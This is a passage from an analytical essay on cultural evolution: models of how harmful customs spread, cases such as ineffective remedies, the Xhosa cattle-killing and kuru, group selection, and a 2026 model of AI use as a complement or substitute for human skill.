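Suppose a variant leaves its carriers with a fifth fewer children (s = 0.2). If 80 per cent of learning comes from parents, the variant spreads only if b exceeds 0.8, which means that people who learn outside the family must be nearly twice as likely to adopt it as its share of the population would suggest. If only 20 per cent comes from parents, a bias of just over 0.05 is enough. With b = 0.2, the variant would shrink by 12 per cent a generation where 80 per cent of learning comes from parents and grow by 12 per cent a generation where 20 per cent does, although its appeal and its effect on the number of children are the same in both populations.

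The calculation assumes that the variant harms its carriers only by reducing their fertility. They live as long as anyone else and influence just as many people outside their families. If the variant killed a fraction s of its carriers before they could have children or teach anybody, learners would meet fewer of them, and the condition would become b > s / [(1 − s)(1 − v)]. This condition is much stricter, as the table shows for s = 0.2.

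| Share of learning that comes from parents | Bias needed if carriers have a fifth fewer children | Bias needed if a fifth of carriers die before they teach |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| None | Any bias above 0 | 0.25 |

So even when parents teach nothing, a deadly variant needs a strong bias to spread, while a variant that only reduces births needs hardly any. This suggests that customs that leave people with fewer children, less money or less contentment, but alive and able to pass the customs on, should be far more common than customs that kill quickly.

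The formula also assumes that the bias stays the same from one generation to the next, each child has a single cultural parent, nobody drops the variant after trying it, and communities don't compete with one another. It covers only the early stage, when the variant is rare, and doesn't show how common the variant will eventually become. It is also questionable whether a single number can measure a variant's appeal. MindBlog's *Cultural and Biological evolution similar, or not?* (2009) quotes work by Strimling and colleagues, who found that a consistent measure of a variant's cultural success exists when people can learn many times, whichever route the variant takes, but may not exist when they have only a few chances to learn.

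The share of learning that comes from parents has probably been falling for a long time. Schools, newspapers and television moved learning away from parents, and chatbots may continue the trend. By this reasoning, each of them lowered the threshold for harmful variants to spread, even if it introduced no bias of its own. The same applies to useful variants that parents would have been slow to adopt.

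### Remedies that spread because they don't work

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) identifies a way harmful practices can spread even though nobody prefers them. People have taken a drink made from rotting snakes for leprosy and eaten vulture for syphilis. When Malaysia required traditional medicines to be registered, it received almost 25,000 applications and rejected 37.3 per cent of them as unsafe or ineffective.

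In the model, sick people try remedies that they see others using. They judge a remedy only by its effect on themselves, because another user might have a different illness or might have recovered without it. The more slowly they recover, the sooner they give the remedy up.

A useless remedy therefore has a disadvantage and an advantage. Its users are quicker to abandon it, but they also stay ill for longer, and while they are ill other people see them using it. Tanaka and colleagues measure success by the average number of people whom one user converts:

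converts = a / (d + h + g).

Here a is the number of people a sick user converts per year, d is the yearly death rate, h is the rate at which users abandon the remedy, and g is the rate at which they recover. The recovery rate is in the denominator because a user who gets well stops displaying the remedy.

With the paper's standard values, a sick user converts 12 people a year, and an untreated illness lasts two months on average, so the recovery rate g is 6 a year. Users of an inert remedy abandon it at a rate of 2 a year, and the death rate is only 0.024. Each user therefore converts 12 / (6 + 2 + 0.024), or about 1.5 people, and the remedy spreads. A remedy that doubles the speed of recovery raises g to 12 and cuts abandonment to 0.1. Each of its users converts 12 / (12 + 0.1 + 0.024), or about 0.99 people. This is slightly fewer than the one needed to replace each user, so the effective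 remedy slowly dies out.

A harmful remedy can gain even more converts if people are reluctant to give it up. Under the standard values, users drop a remedy after about nine days if it completely prevents recovery. If they persisted four times as long, perhaps because the remedy was expensive to learn or the community expected it of them, the remedy with the most converts would be one that lengthened the illness from two months to almost four.

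The result depends heavily on who displays the remedy. Suppose that people who have recovered keep recommending it but convert only a tenth as many people per year as the sick do. An inert remedy then produces about 1.9 converts per user and the effective one about 11.3. The gap arises because satisfied users of the effective remedy keep recommending it for nearly nine years on average, while users of the inert one give it up within about six months of recovering. Recurring illnesses also favour remedies that work, because each relapse gives a loyal user another chance to display them. Preventive remedies spread less well than cures because people who stay healthy rarely show anyone what they are taking.

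The same reasoning explains why there are fewer useless ways of finding food than useless medicines. Hunger returns every day, doesn't go away by itself, and makes failure obvious. More generally, culture follows people's interests more closely where they can check the results for themselves.

The model includes no data on how any actual remedy spread, and its assumption that people copy without regard to results is open to challenge. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that if patients told one another honestly what had worked, people could adopt effective remedies more often than ineffective ones and abandon them less often.

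Talk can make matters worse by making a treatment seem more effective than it is. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. After about six months, 64 of 69 reviewers (93 per cent) reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared with 19 of 71 participants (27 per cent) in a trial. The average loss was about 25 kilograms in the reviews and 7 in the trials. The gap was similar in every period from 1996 to 2012, so a burst of paid reviews is unlikely to have produced it.

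Part of the gap may arise because people whose diet isn't working give up long before six months. The reviews look the same to a reader whether disappointed dieters quit early or were too embarrassed to write. In follow-up experiments, people were more willing to start a diet after seeing typical reviews than after seeing reviews that matched its true effect.

*The Cultural Evolution of Medical Technologies* (Hong 2023) models another source of error, in which a patient tries one treatment, switches to a second if nothing happens, and credits the second when he recovers. If the illness ends by itself, whatever treatment people tend to try last can gain a good reputation. All three mechanisms could operate together, and none requires people to be stupid or deceived. By the standard of welfare, ineffective remedies are good evidence for premise 1, since patients want to get well and the remedies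 don't help.

### Small families

Falling birth rates are a much larger and more disputed case. Families have become smaller in most of the world since the nineteenth century, often first among the educated and well-off, who could best have afforded more children. If natural selection had made people good at maximising their descendants, the rich would have had the largest families.

Boyd and Richerson explain the change through prestige. In an industrial society, positions such as teacher, manager or official require long training, and people who postpone having children are more likely to reach them. These positions give them more influence over what others learn. A preference for small families can then spread along with the other habits of successful people. In the illustrative condition, mass schooling lowered v and prestige supplied b.

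Brazilian television offers some support for the idea that people learn family size from people outside their family. The economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread of the Globo network, whose soap operas mostly featured women with one child or none. Women had fewer births in areas that received the signal. Still, television can't be the main cause of a decline in fertility that began a century before it.

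Economists have explanations for falling birth rates that don't require couples to copy anyone. On a farm, children work from an early age and later support their parents. In a city they need years of schooling, and a mother who stays at home gives up a wage. As fewer children died, couples also needed fewer births to have the family they wanted.

A more biological version of the argument holds that small families are a good reproductive strategy, because parents who concentrate their resources on two children may have more grandchildren. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants. Small families raised the descendants' education and income but reduced their number, so in Sweden they were maladaptive by the biologists' standard.

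Another explanation for smaller families is evolutionary mismatch. For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for their babies had children whether or not they had planned a large family, so there was little selection for a strong desire for many children. Once contraception separated sex from reproduction, people without that desire could have fewer children. This explains why people can choose small families, but not why they began to want them when they did. The explanations are compatible, and imitation may have determined how quickly couples responded to new costs and new methods.

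Selection might eventually reverse the trend toward having fewer children. People who want many children, whether because of their genes or their upbringing, leave more descendants, and some of those descendants inherit that desire. Hanson's forecast that the Amish and similar groups will come to dominate the world's population rests on this reasoning.

Whether a norm of large families spreads depends on how many children keep their parents' ways. Suppose couples in a religious group raise four children each, while other couples in the society raise two. If every child stays, the group doubles each generation. If half leave, it stops growing, and if more than half leave, it shrinks. Groups like the Amish grow because they limit outside schooling and media, which keeps the share of children who stay high. If their members began to learn as much from outsiders as other people do, the advantage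 could disappear. Genetic selection for a stronger desire for children would be harder to escape, but it would probably take many generations, while family norms have changed within decades.

Small families support premise 1 less clearly than useless medicines do, because having fewer children needn't make anyone's life worse.

### Rogers' paradox and critical learners

Cultural learning can go wrong in so many ways that its benefits need explaining too. By 1988, neither of the founding books had settled whether natural selection keeps culture useful. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman hadn't modelled genes and culture evolving together, and Boyd and Richerson based their answer to the argument from natural origins on models in which the two evolved separately. Rogers tried to fill this gap with an imaginary species he called the snerdwump.

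Some snerdwumps learn by trial and error, which takes effort but gives them up-to-date information. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort but may give them outdated information. *Model 18*, another of Mesoudi's tutorials, uses convenient numbers. Every animal starts with a fitness of 1 (its expected reproductive success) and gains another 1 if it behaves correctly. Trial and error succeeds half the time and the effort lowers fitness by 0.2, so individual learners have an average fitness of 1.3. The environment changes in one generation out of ten, which makes all the old behaviour wrong.

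The first copier imitates an individual learner, who is right half the time, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the environment hasn't changed. Its average fitness is therefore 1.45, compared with 1.3 for individual learners, so copiers multiply. As they do, they increasingly copy other copiers, fewer animals learn for themselves, and mistakes last longer after each change in the environment. The copiers' average fitness falls until it also reaches 1.3. At that point 83 per cent of the population are copiers, and the population's average fitness is no higher than it was before anyone copied.

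In Rogers' paradox, natural selection favours copying at every step, yet the average animal gains nothing. This refutes the simple version of the argument from natural origins, because it shows that an ability can evolve without raising average fitness. But the copiers end up no worse off than their ancestors, so Rogers' model shows that the benefit of copying can be lost, but not that culture can harm its members.

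Rogers also worked out how closely learned behaviour follows what is best for reproduction. The correlation between behaviour and environment equals the efficiency of individual learning divided by the efficiency of social learning, where efficiency is the share of the possible benefit that a learner keeps after losses from learning and from errors. If trial and error has an efficiency of 0.9 and copying 0.95, the correlation is 0.95, and a biologist who ignored culture could explain about 90 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If the efficiency of trial and error drops to 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.21 and the biologist could explain only about 4 per cent. Biology therefore constrains some parts of culture tightly and others hardly at all. Rogers suggests that the choice of which animals to hunt is tightly constrained, because conditions change quickly and hunters must keep checking,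 while hunting techniques are harder to discover alone and may vary more freely.

He warned that the model was far too simple to describe human culture. It leaves out any tendency to copy successful individuals or prefer useful behaviour, and its animals never improve on what they copy. Above all, each animal must either copy or experiment, while people do both.

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added learners who copy first, check whether the result is satisfactory, and experiment only if it isn't. These critical learners always do better than pure copiers and usually better than pure individual learners. In the tutorial's version, their average fitness rises from about 1.5 when they are rare to more than 1.8 when everyone learns this way. Pure copiers become less successful as they spread because they depend on fresh information but produce none. Critical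 learners produce new information when they experiment, so the next generation has more correct behaviour to copy.

Making the population more realistic doesn't by itself remove the paradox. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to Rogers' model and found that pure copying still didn't raise average fitness. To raise it, culture must make individual learning easier or more accurate.

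People seem to be critical learners to a degree. Young children imitate almost compulsively, while adolescents and adults experiment more with what they have learned. According to Enquist and colleagues, critical learning can fail if people copy very inaccurately, if the environment changes very quickly, or if learning from others takes much more effort than learning alone. It also requires learners to notice when something isn't working. A fisherman with an empty net knows at once, but a patient with a slow illness, a parent choosing a method of discipline or a country choosing a school system may wait years for an answer and then misread it. Critical learning restores the benefit of culture where feedback is good, but premise 1 was already least worrying there.

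### Are people harder to mislead than the theory suggests?

Some researchers think that all these models make people too passive. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, Gabora (2013) argues that theories based on selection treat people as imitators who hand on ready-made packages of culture, when in fact people put ideas into their own words, adapt them and combine them with others. She argues that these deliberate changes build up so much faster than changes due to selection that selection explains little. This is a serious objection to using the models to predict what culture will look like, but it is less reassuring about harm, because people can use the same creativity to make a fraud more convincing or a superstition more comforting.

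In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more directly that people are not gullible. He reasons that communication could not have evolved if listeners had been easy to fool, because listeners who were repeatedly harmed by it would have stopped listening. People therefore check what they hear against what they already believe, ask for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. When in doubt, they tend to reject the message.

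Mercier cites evidence that mass persuasion usually achieves less than the persuaders hope. Political advertising changes few votes in major elections. Nazi radio propaganda increased antisemitism mainly where it was already strong, and seems to have backfired elsewhere. He also argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, but almost none of the other believers acted as if they seriously thought children were being held there.

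If Mercier is right, the biases in dual-inheritance theory are weaker and more flexible than a fixed value of b implies. People would follow a prestigious person only where the prestige seemed relevant, and a majority only when they lacked better evidence. But even a small b can be enough for a harmful practice to spread when most learning happens outside the family.

Vigilance also depends on the evidence people have. The Atkins reviewers may all have been honest, and a sceptical reader who checked a hundred reviews would have found that they agreed. She would still have been misled because she had no evidence from the people who wrote nothing, and questioning the reviewers' motives or competence would not have helped her.

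Checking new claims against old beliefs protects people from new errors, but it also preserves the errors they already hold. Tanaka and colleagues mention that many people in sub-Saharan Africa attribute mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, to sorcery. Someone who believes this has good reason to find a witchcraft remedy plausible and an antibiotic irrelevant. Jansson describes people more generally as filtering what they learn by how well it fits what they already accept. This favours coherent beliefs, which can still be wrong. He notes that Americans who accept that humans are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, although neither belief is evidence for the other.

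Some false beliefs also lead people to act in ways that harm them. The Xhosa who killed their cattle in 1856 were acting on a prophecy, and they starved as a result. Mercier could fairly reply that a lung disease was already destroying their herds, so the prophecy seemed less absurd to them than it does now. That would explain why vigilant people accepted the prophecy, but it wouldn't show that believing it was harmless.

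Finally, vigilance is no help against costly practices that spread without any false belief, such as joining Instagram because one's friends are all there.

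## Competition between groups as a limit on harmful culture

Vigilance protects only individual people, if it protects them at all. Premise 2 describes a cruder protection for whole communities, in which a variant that ruins its hosts brings down their community and disappears with it. Neither step is certain, because ruined communities sometimes recover and a belief can disappear long before the community that held it.

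### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In April 1856 Nongqawuse, a girl of about fifteen who lived near the Gxarha River in what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, said that strangers had given her a message. The dead would rise and bring healthy cattle if the Xhosa killed their own cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. Her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs, and Sarhili, the senior Xhosa king, ordered his people to obey. Their herds were dying of a lung disease that had arrived from Europe in 1853, and the Xhosa had recently lost a long war against the British.

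In the standard history, *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), the South African historian Jeff Peires estimates that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved to death. Kulveit gives the same figures in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. Nobody counted the dead, but colonial officials recorded that the population of British Kaffraria, one part of the Xhosa lands, fell from about 105,000 to under 38,000 during 1857. That fall includes tens of thousands of people who left to look for work in the Cape Colony. The governor, Sir George Grey, used the famine to break the power of the chiefs and gave much of their land to settlers.

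Kulveit concludes that the belief "died with the community that it destroyed". A reader objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are the second-largest ethnic group in South Africa. That objection is fair if "destroyed" refers to the people, but weaker if it refers to their political independence, which they did lose. But premise 2 requires the belief to have vanished because the community that held it did, and the timing doesn't fit that explanation well.

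The prophecy gave dates for the dead to rise, but they did not rise in August 1856 or in January 1857. Each time, believers blamed the people who had kept or sold their cattle, and the killing went on. The last date was 18 February 1857. By then few cattle were left to kill, and the movement collapsed before the famine reached its height. Many believers survived. Some continued to blame the unbelievers, and many Xhosa later came to think that Grey had tricked Nongqawuse.

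The prophecy seems to have died out mainly because it failed in public and its surviving followers gave it up or explained it away. Kulveit could reply that they gave it up because it had ruined them, which is surely part of the truth. But learning from a disaster is a different process from one community replacing another. People can learn only if they survive and work out what caused the disaster. The cause was unusually easy to work out here because the prophecy was for a particular day. Most harmful customs don't involve a prediction that can fail so plainly.

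People can also invent another such belief after one dies out. A few years before Nongqawuse, the prophet Mlanjeni had told the Xhosa to sacrifice some of their cattle. In 2023 the Kenyan police began to uncover graves in the Shakahola forest, where more than 400 followers of a preacher had died, many of them after starving themselves to meet Jesus.

### What selection between groups requires

Cultural group selection occurs when a cultural variant spreads because the groups that hold it outlast or absorb other groups, or attract imitators. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, this requires that groups differ in their institutions or typical behaviour, and that some of these group traits spread further than others.

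Most biologists doubt that selection between groups has much effect on genes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that migration soon makes groups genetically alike unless it is very rare or something powerful keeps creating new differences. Migrants can adopt their neighbours' habits but not their genes, so cultural differences can survive a good deal of migration if newcomers take up local customs faster than further newcomers arrive.

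A formula shows how large the differences must be. Suppose a variant gives each person who holds it an advantage A over others in the same group, perhaps because it wins admirers. Suppose also that a group's success falls by G as the variant goes from absent to universal. Let F be the share of all the variation in the trait that lies between groups rather than within them. F is 0 if every group has the same mixture of people, and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ. Selection within groups makes the variant more common in proportion to A(1 − F), while selection between groups makes it less common in proportion to GF. The variant declines if GF is greater than A(1 − F), or

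G / A > (1 − F) / F.

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) used survey answers about values and beliefs to estimate F for culture between neighbouring countries. Their estimate was about 0.08, compared with about 0.005 for genes. With F at 0.08, the variant declines if the harm to the group is more than 11.5 times the advantage to the individual. With F at 0.005, the harm would have to be more than 199 times the advantage. Selection between groups can therefore act much more strongly on culture than on genes, but a variant with strong personal appeal can still do its group a lot of harm before this selection makes it decline. Anything that makes neighbouring societies more alike lowers F and raises the threshold. If F fell to 0.01, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the advantage.

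Survey answers may overstate the differences that matter in competition between groups, because only behaviour can make a group succeed or fail, and people don't always live by the values they profess. Smith's sceptical review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), gives the example of the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters.

Smith accepts that some groups have displaced others because of their culture, as farmers displaced hunter-gatherers, but he doubts the usual explanation of how groups stay different. Early models relied on conformity, but in experiments on cooperation people rarely conform for its own sake. They tend to copy whoever earns the most, who is often the most selfish player. This copying reduces cooperation that requires personal sacrifice within a group.

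The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that customs have clear enough lines of descent for selection to work in this way. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises his argument that people combine what they learn from many others with what they find out for themselves, so a cultural variant seldom has an identifiable parent. If he is right, the fall of a community does not reliably remove a custom, because people elsewhere may hold parts of it and can put them together again.

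### Punishment can keep almost any norm in place

Punishment is a stronger candidate than conformity for keeping groups different. Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992) analyses how punishment can sustain any behaviour, not only cooperation.

In a hypothetical village of 31 households, custom obliges each household to hold a funeral feast that costs it 10 a year and benefits nobody. If one household refuses, each of the other 30 withdraws help worth 1. Refusing saves the household 10 but loses it help worth 30, so it holds the feast. A neighbour who went on helping the offender would lose help in turn, so few do. Once everybody complies, there is hardly anyone to punish, so households lose almost nothing by maintaining the threat. Every household would be better off by 10 if all the feasts stopped, but none can gain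 by stopping alone.

The same threat could make the households maintain an irrigation ditch whose benefits far outweighed the work. Punishment can sustain feasts just as easily as ditches, so a village may have one or the other because of some accident in its past.

Experiments provide some support. Richerson and colleagues describe games in which players can contribute to a common fund. Contributions tend to fall towards zero over the rounds unless players can punish those who give little. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran such a game in sixteen places around the world. In some of them, players also punished the people who gave the most, and cooperation stayed low. These results show that people will punish helpful behaviour, but the games lasted only ten rounds, so they can't show how long a bad norm would survive.

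In Boyd and Richerson's theory, competition between groups selects among norms. Villages with ditches grow, win wars or attract settlers, while villages with ruinous feasts dwindle. Theorists call this equilibrium selection because each of the competing arrangements is stable on its own. Selfish members do worse where everyone punishes offenders, so equilibrium selection avoids the usual objection to group selection, which is that selfish members do better than generous ones inside every group.

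Smith suggests another answer, that people evaluate the norms they inherit and, where they can, reshape them to suit themselves. The result is often good for the group, because most people do better when their group does. This would correct a bad norm much faster than waiting for the village to fail. But it depends on people seeing how the norm harms them and having enough influence to change it. A custom that enriches a chief and impoverishes everyone else could last as long as the chief stays in power.

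### How long selection took in New Guinea

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) examined whether groups fail often enough for competition between them to matter. They used ethnographers' records of warfare among clans in New Guinea, many from before or soon after colonial governments took control, to find how often clans ceased to exist. From this rate they calculated that a trait beneficial to groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of the groups in a region.

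Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared per generation of 25 years, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35 per cent of men died in war, the rate was 18 per cent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* attributes a lower rate of 10 per cent every 25 years to the same study. Despite the difference, both rates imply a very slow process.

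A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 90 per cent of clans have a harmful custom, that the custom doubles a clan's chance of disappearing in each generation, and that surviving clans split to fill the empty places. The table gives the time until only 10 per cent of clans have the custom. The rates are published, but the doubling is invented and the method is much cruder than that of Soltis and his co-authors.

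| Clans without the custom that disappear per generation | Clans with the custom that disappear per generation | Time for the custom to fall from 90% to 10% of clans |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 3.2% | 6,700 years |
| 10% | 20% | 930 years |
| 16.7% | 33.4% | 490 years |
| 31.3% | 62.6% | 180 years |

Even where clans failed most often, a custom that doubled a clan's risk of failing would have lasted for about seven generations. The calculation also overstates how fast competition removes harmful customs, because it assumes that a custom vanishes with its clan and that clans never copy one another's bad habits. In practice, most members of a beaten clan scattered and joined clans where they had relatives, so their custom disappeared only if they gave it up there.

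According to Turchin, clans in New Guinea fought and replaced other clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared most of their customs. Whole language groups seldom died out, which is why the island still has more than a thousand languages. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, where open country allowed one people after another to sweep across thousands of kilometres and replace the languages they found. A custom shared by every clan in a valley therefore almost always survived the wars between them, however many clans those wars destroyed.

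### Kuru and the Fore

The Fore, who live in the eastern highlands of New Guinea, had a custom of this kind. When someone died, relatives, mostly women and children, cooked and ate the body as an act of mourning. Women ate the brain. The anthropologist Shirley Lindenbaum learned that the practice had spread to the Fore from the north and had reached the southern Fore within living memory.

Early in the twentieth century, someone in the region probably died of a rare brain disease that can arise spontaneously. The people who ate the body caught it, and others caught it from them. The disease, which the Fore called kuru, caused trembling and loss of balance and was always fatal, usually within a year. At its peak in the late 1950s, it killed about 200 people a year, most of them women and children, in a population of a few tens of thousands. Some villages had few adult women left. More than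 2,700 people have died of kuru since doctors began keeping records in 1957.

The Fore knew they were in danger, but they believed that sorcery caused kuru. In the early 1960s they held large public meetings at which speakers begged sorcerers to stop. They had little chance of finding the real cause because the disease took years to appear, often more than ten. John Collinge and colleagues (2006) found eleven people who had fallen ill between 1996 and 2004, at least 34 years after their last possible exposure. A woman could take part in many funerals, teach her daughters to do the same and fall ill long afterwards, with nothing to connect her illness to a meal.

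Australian patrol officers and missionaries suppressed the custom in the 1950s because they objected to cannibalism, without knowing that it spread kuru. New cases among children stopped soon after the custom ended. Strong evidence linking the disease to the funerals came only in the 1960s, when scientists passed kuru to chimpanzees.

Kuru and the custom had coexisted for perhaps forty years by then. Judging by the table, selection between groups would have needed centuries to remove the custom, so forty years is too short to show that it would have failed. But the case shows that a custom can kill a large part of a community for a generation or more before anything stops it. It also fits the illustrative condition for the spread of a harmful variant, since kuru often killed women only after they had taught the custom to their daughters.

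Natural selection had begun to act on the Fore's genes instead. Simon Mead and colleagues (2009) found a genetic variant that seems to protect against kuru. Some people from the worst-affected area carried it, but none of the kuru patients tested did. Over enough generations, the Fore might have become resistant to the disease while keeping the funerals.

### Imitating successful neighbours

Better customs can also spread when people copy successful neighbours or move to join them. In Boyd and Richerson's model of imitation, *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), people compare themselves mostly with members of their own group but sometimes with members of others. If a neighbouring group's norm makes its members visibly better off, a few people near the border adopt it. Once enough of them have adopted it, following the norm also benefits people within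 their own group, so it takes over there and spreads to the next group. Imitation also allows a society to combine good norms that began in different places, which is much harder when norms spread only by one whole group displacing another.

Richerson and Boyd use early Christianity as an example. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that it grew from about 1,000 followers in AD 40 to about six million in AD 300, or roughly 40 per cent per decade. He attributed this partly to the care Christians gave one another during epidemics, which saved lives and impressed outsiders. His starting figure is a guess, and some historians explain the growth differently. But if the estimate is roughly right, Christian norms spread through much of the Roman Empire in less time than clan warfare would have needed to spread one norm through part of New Guinea.

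People can copy only what they can see, but group survival can also spread practices that are hidden from outsiders. The study of Maine lobstering, which examines gangs of fishermen who defend their own stretches of coast, uses radios and bookkeeping as examples. A neighbouring gang can notice the antennas on successful boats and buy radios, but it can't see good bookkeeping. Good bookkeeping might still spread if gangs that kept poor accounts went out of business.

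Success bias can mislead whole countries too. Countries that copied the schools and factories of rich nations often also adopted their small families and cigarettes. Imitation therefore removes a harmful custom quickly if the harm is visible and people attribute it correctly. It does little about a custom like the Fore funerals, because neighbours could not have traced the harm to the funerals.

### Whom the limit protected

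Selection between groups favours whatever helps a group to prevail, including some practices that do people great harm. The Turkana of northern Kenya regularly raid neighbouring peoples for cattle, in parties that average about 300 men. They punish cowards and disapprove of raids on other Turkana. Sarah Mathew and Boyd (2011) found that raiding between peoples caused about half of the deaths of adult men, while violence among the Turkana themselves caused about 1 per cent. Selection between groups should produce norms like these, which keep the peace among the Turkana and help them fight other peoples, even though a very large number of young men die as a result.

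Kulveit acknowledges that the worst ideologies that last tend to direct harm at other groups, since this leaves the community that carries them intact. The need for living hosts has therefore restrained cultural variants that destroy their own followers much more than those that destroy outsiders. It has also done little to restrain customs that make life worse without weakening the group, such as cruelty to wives or servants, so a society can treat half its members badly for a thousand years if its rivals do the same.

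Competition between groups was also too slow to explain the end of many harmful practices in the historical record. Colonial officials suppressed the Fore funerals in about a decade, for reasons of their own. The Xhosa abandoned the cattle-killing within a year, after it had failed. In both cases the practice ended long before competition could have removed it. When competition did remove harmful practices, it did so through conquest and famine. Hanson argues that modern societies die out too rarely for it to work at all.

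Premise 2 is therefore partly true. Before AI, no cultural variant could outlast everyone who carried it, which limited the harm it could do, much as a disease that kills too quickly runs out of people to infect. But a variant could do a great deal of harm before reaching that limit. Short of that limit, people were protected mostly by their ability to notice harm, argue about its causes and copy neighbours who lived better. It is therefore an overstatement to say that AI would remove a strong natural safeguard. A greater danger is the one in premise 5, that harm might grow faster than people can correct it.

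### A model of AI use in competing groups

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies cultural group selection to AI. Its simulation includes three kinds of people. Some use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. Others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. The rest use no AI.

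In Zhong and colleagues' model, everybody in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person available, whose skill is z. Most fall short and a few do better. α is the size of the typical error, and β measures how widely the results vary. They assume that AI reduces both, and that using it as a substitute reduces both by more. They took the basic model from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who used it to explain why large populations can maintain more complicated technology than small ones.

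In a group of N people who all use AI in the same way, the average newcomer reaches a skill of about z − α + 0.58β, and the best newcomer reaches about z − α + β(ln N + 0.58). For 1,000 people, ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is 6.9. Variety (β) therefore affects the best result much more than the average, which depends mostly on keeping errors (α) small. The best result matters because the next generation will copy the person who achieved it.

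The table shows this calculation for 1,000 people, using the invented values α = 6 and β = 1. The effects of AI come from one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons, in which an AI complement cuts errors by 20 per cent and variety by 5 per cent, while an AI substitute halves both.

| Use of AI | Average newcomer compared with the person copied | Change in the group's best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
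| None | −5.4 | +1.5 |
| Complement | −4.3 | +2.3 |
| Substitute | −2.7 | +0.7 |

Each person does best by using AI as a substitute, but a group in which everyone does so improves most slowly. Variety helps the whole group because everyone benefits when a few people stumble on something better. But most people who try something different do worse, so nobody has much reason to try. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, a population that increasingly used AI as a substitute led at first, but one that increasingly used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations.

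Whether people get that far depends on whom they copy. In the model, they also copy the AI habits of people they meet, and are more likely to copy more skilled people. If anyone can meet anyone, using AI as a substitute always takes over, because those who use it that way are more skilled in every generation. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10 per cent of its members using it as a complement, and one with 10 per cent using it as a substitute. When people learned mostly from their own group, the complement group had time to become more skilled than the others, which then began to copy its habits. The result also held with ten groups.

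Use as a complement spread through the population only when the boundaries between groups were strong. Over 100 runs at each setting, this required more than about 90 per cent of encounters to be within the group. In one run it won at 85 per cent, but the settings reported for that run give both kinds of user the same reduction in error. That would remove the individual advantage of substitution on which the argument depends, so unless the figure is a misprint, that run is weak evidence about the problem.

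Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support. Experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but nobody has measured its effect over many generations of learning. They also mention that AI could speed up each round of learning, so that culture reached a high level before stalling. The model measures skill, not welfare, and the AI in it can't improve or discover anything.

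They recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a variety of specialised AI models on different data. The second may matter more. In the simulation, each person's result varies independently of everyone else's, so each group loses variety separately. If a hundred separate companies all relied on the same chatbot, competition would have few differences between them to select from.

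## Memes as parasites, and what happens when they change hosts

Kulveit's case for the replacement version of the separation claim relies on comparing harmful ideas to parasites. The comparison is about fifty years old and comes from memetics, a theory of culture that most researchers have abandoned.

### Memes from Dawkins to Blackmore

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word meme in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), a book mostly about genes. He called a gene a replicator, meaning something that affects the world in ways that lead to more copies of itself. Natural selection favours genes that produce more copies, even at the expense of the animals that carry them. For example, a bee that dies defending its queen has no offspring but protects relatives that share its genes.

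Dawkins thought that a tune, a catchphrase or a belief could be a replicator too. A meme is a cultural variant regarded as something with its own reproductive success. Gabora lists the three properties Dawkins thought a replicator needs: longevity (it lasts long enough to produce copies), fecundity (it can produce them) and fidelity (the copies still resemble the original after several rounds). Memes, like viruses, have no wishes, so calling a meme selfish only means that it has features that make it spread, whether or not they help anyone.

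The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the idea in the 1990s and asked *cui bono?*, or who benefits? He pointed out that when a custom looks well designed, the design might serve only the spread of the custom itself, though people tend to assume that it serves the custom's followers, their community or their rulers. He expected most memes to be harmless or useful, like most of the microbes in the human body.

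The psychologist Susan Blackmore took the theory furthest in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She argued that once our ancestors could imitate one another, memes competed for their brains, and that this competition drove the evolution of larger brains despite the energy they use. Dual-inheritance theorists usually regard the capacity for culture as an adaptation that helped people survive, whereas Blackmore saw memes as more like parasites that later became partners.

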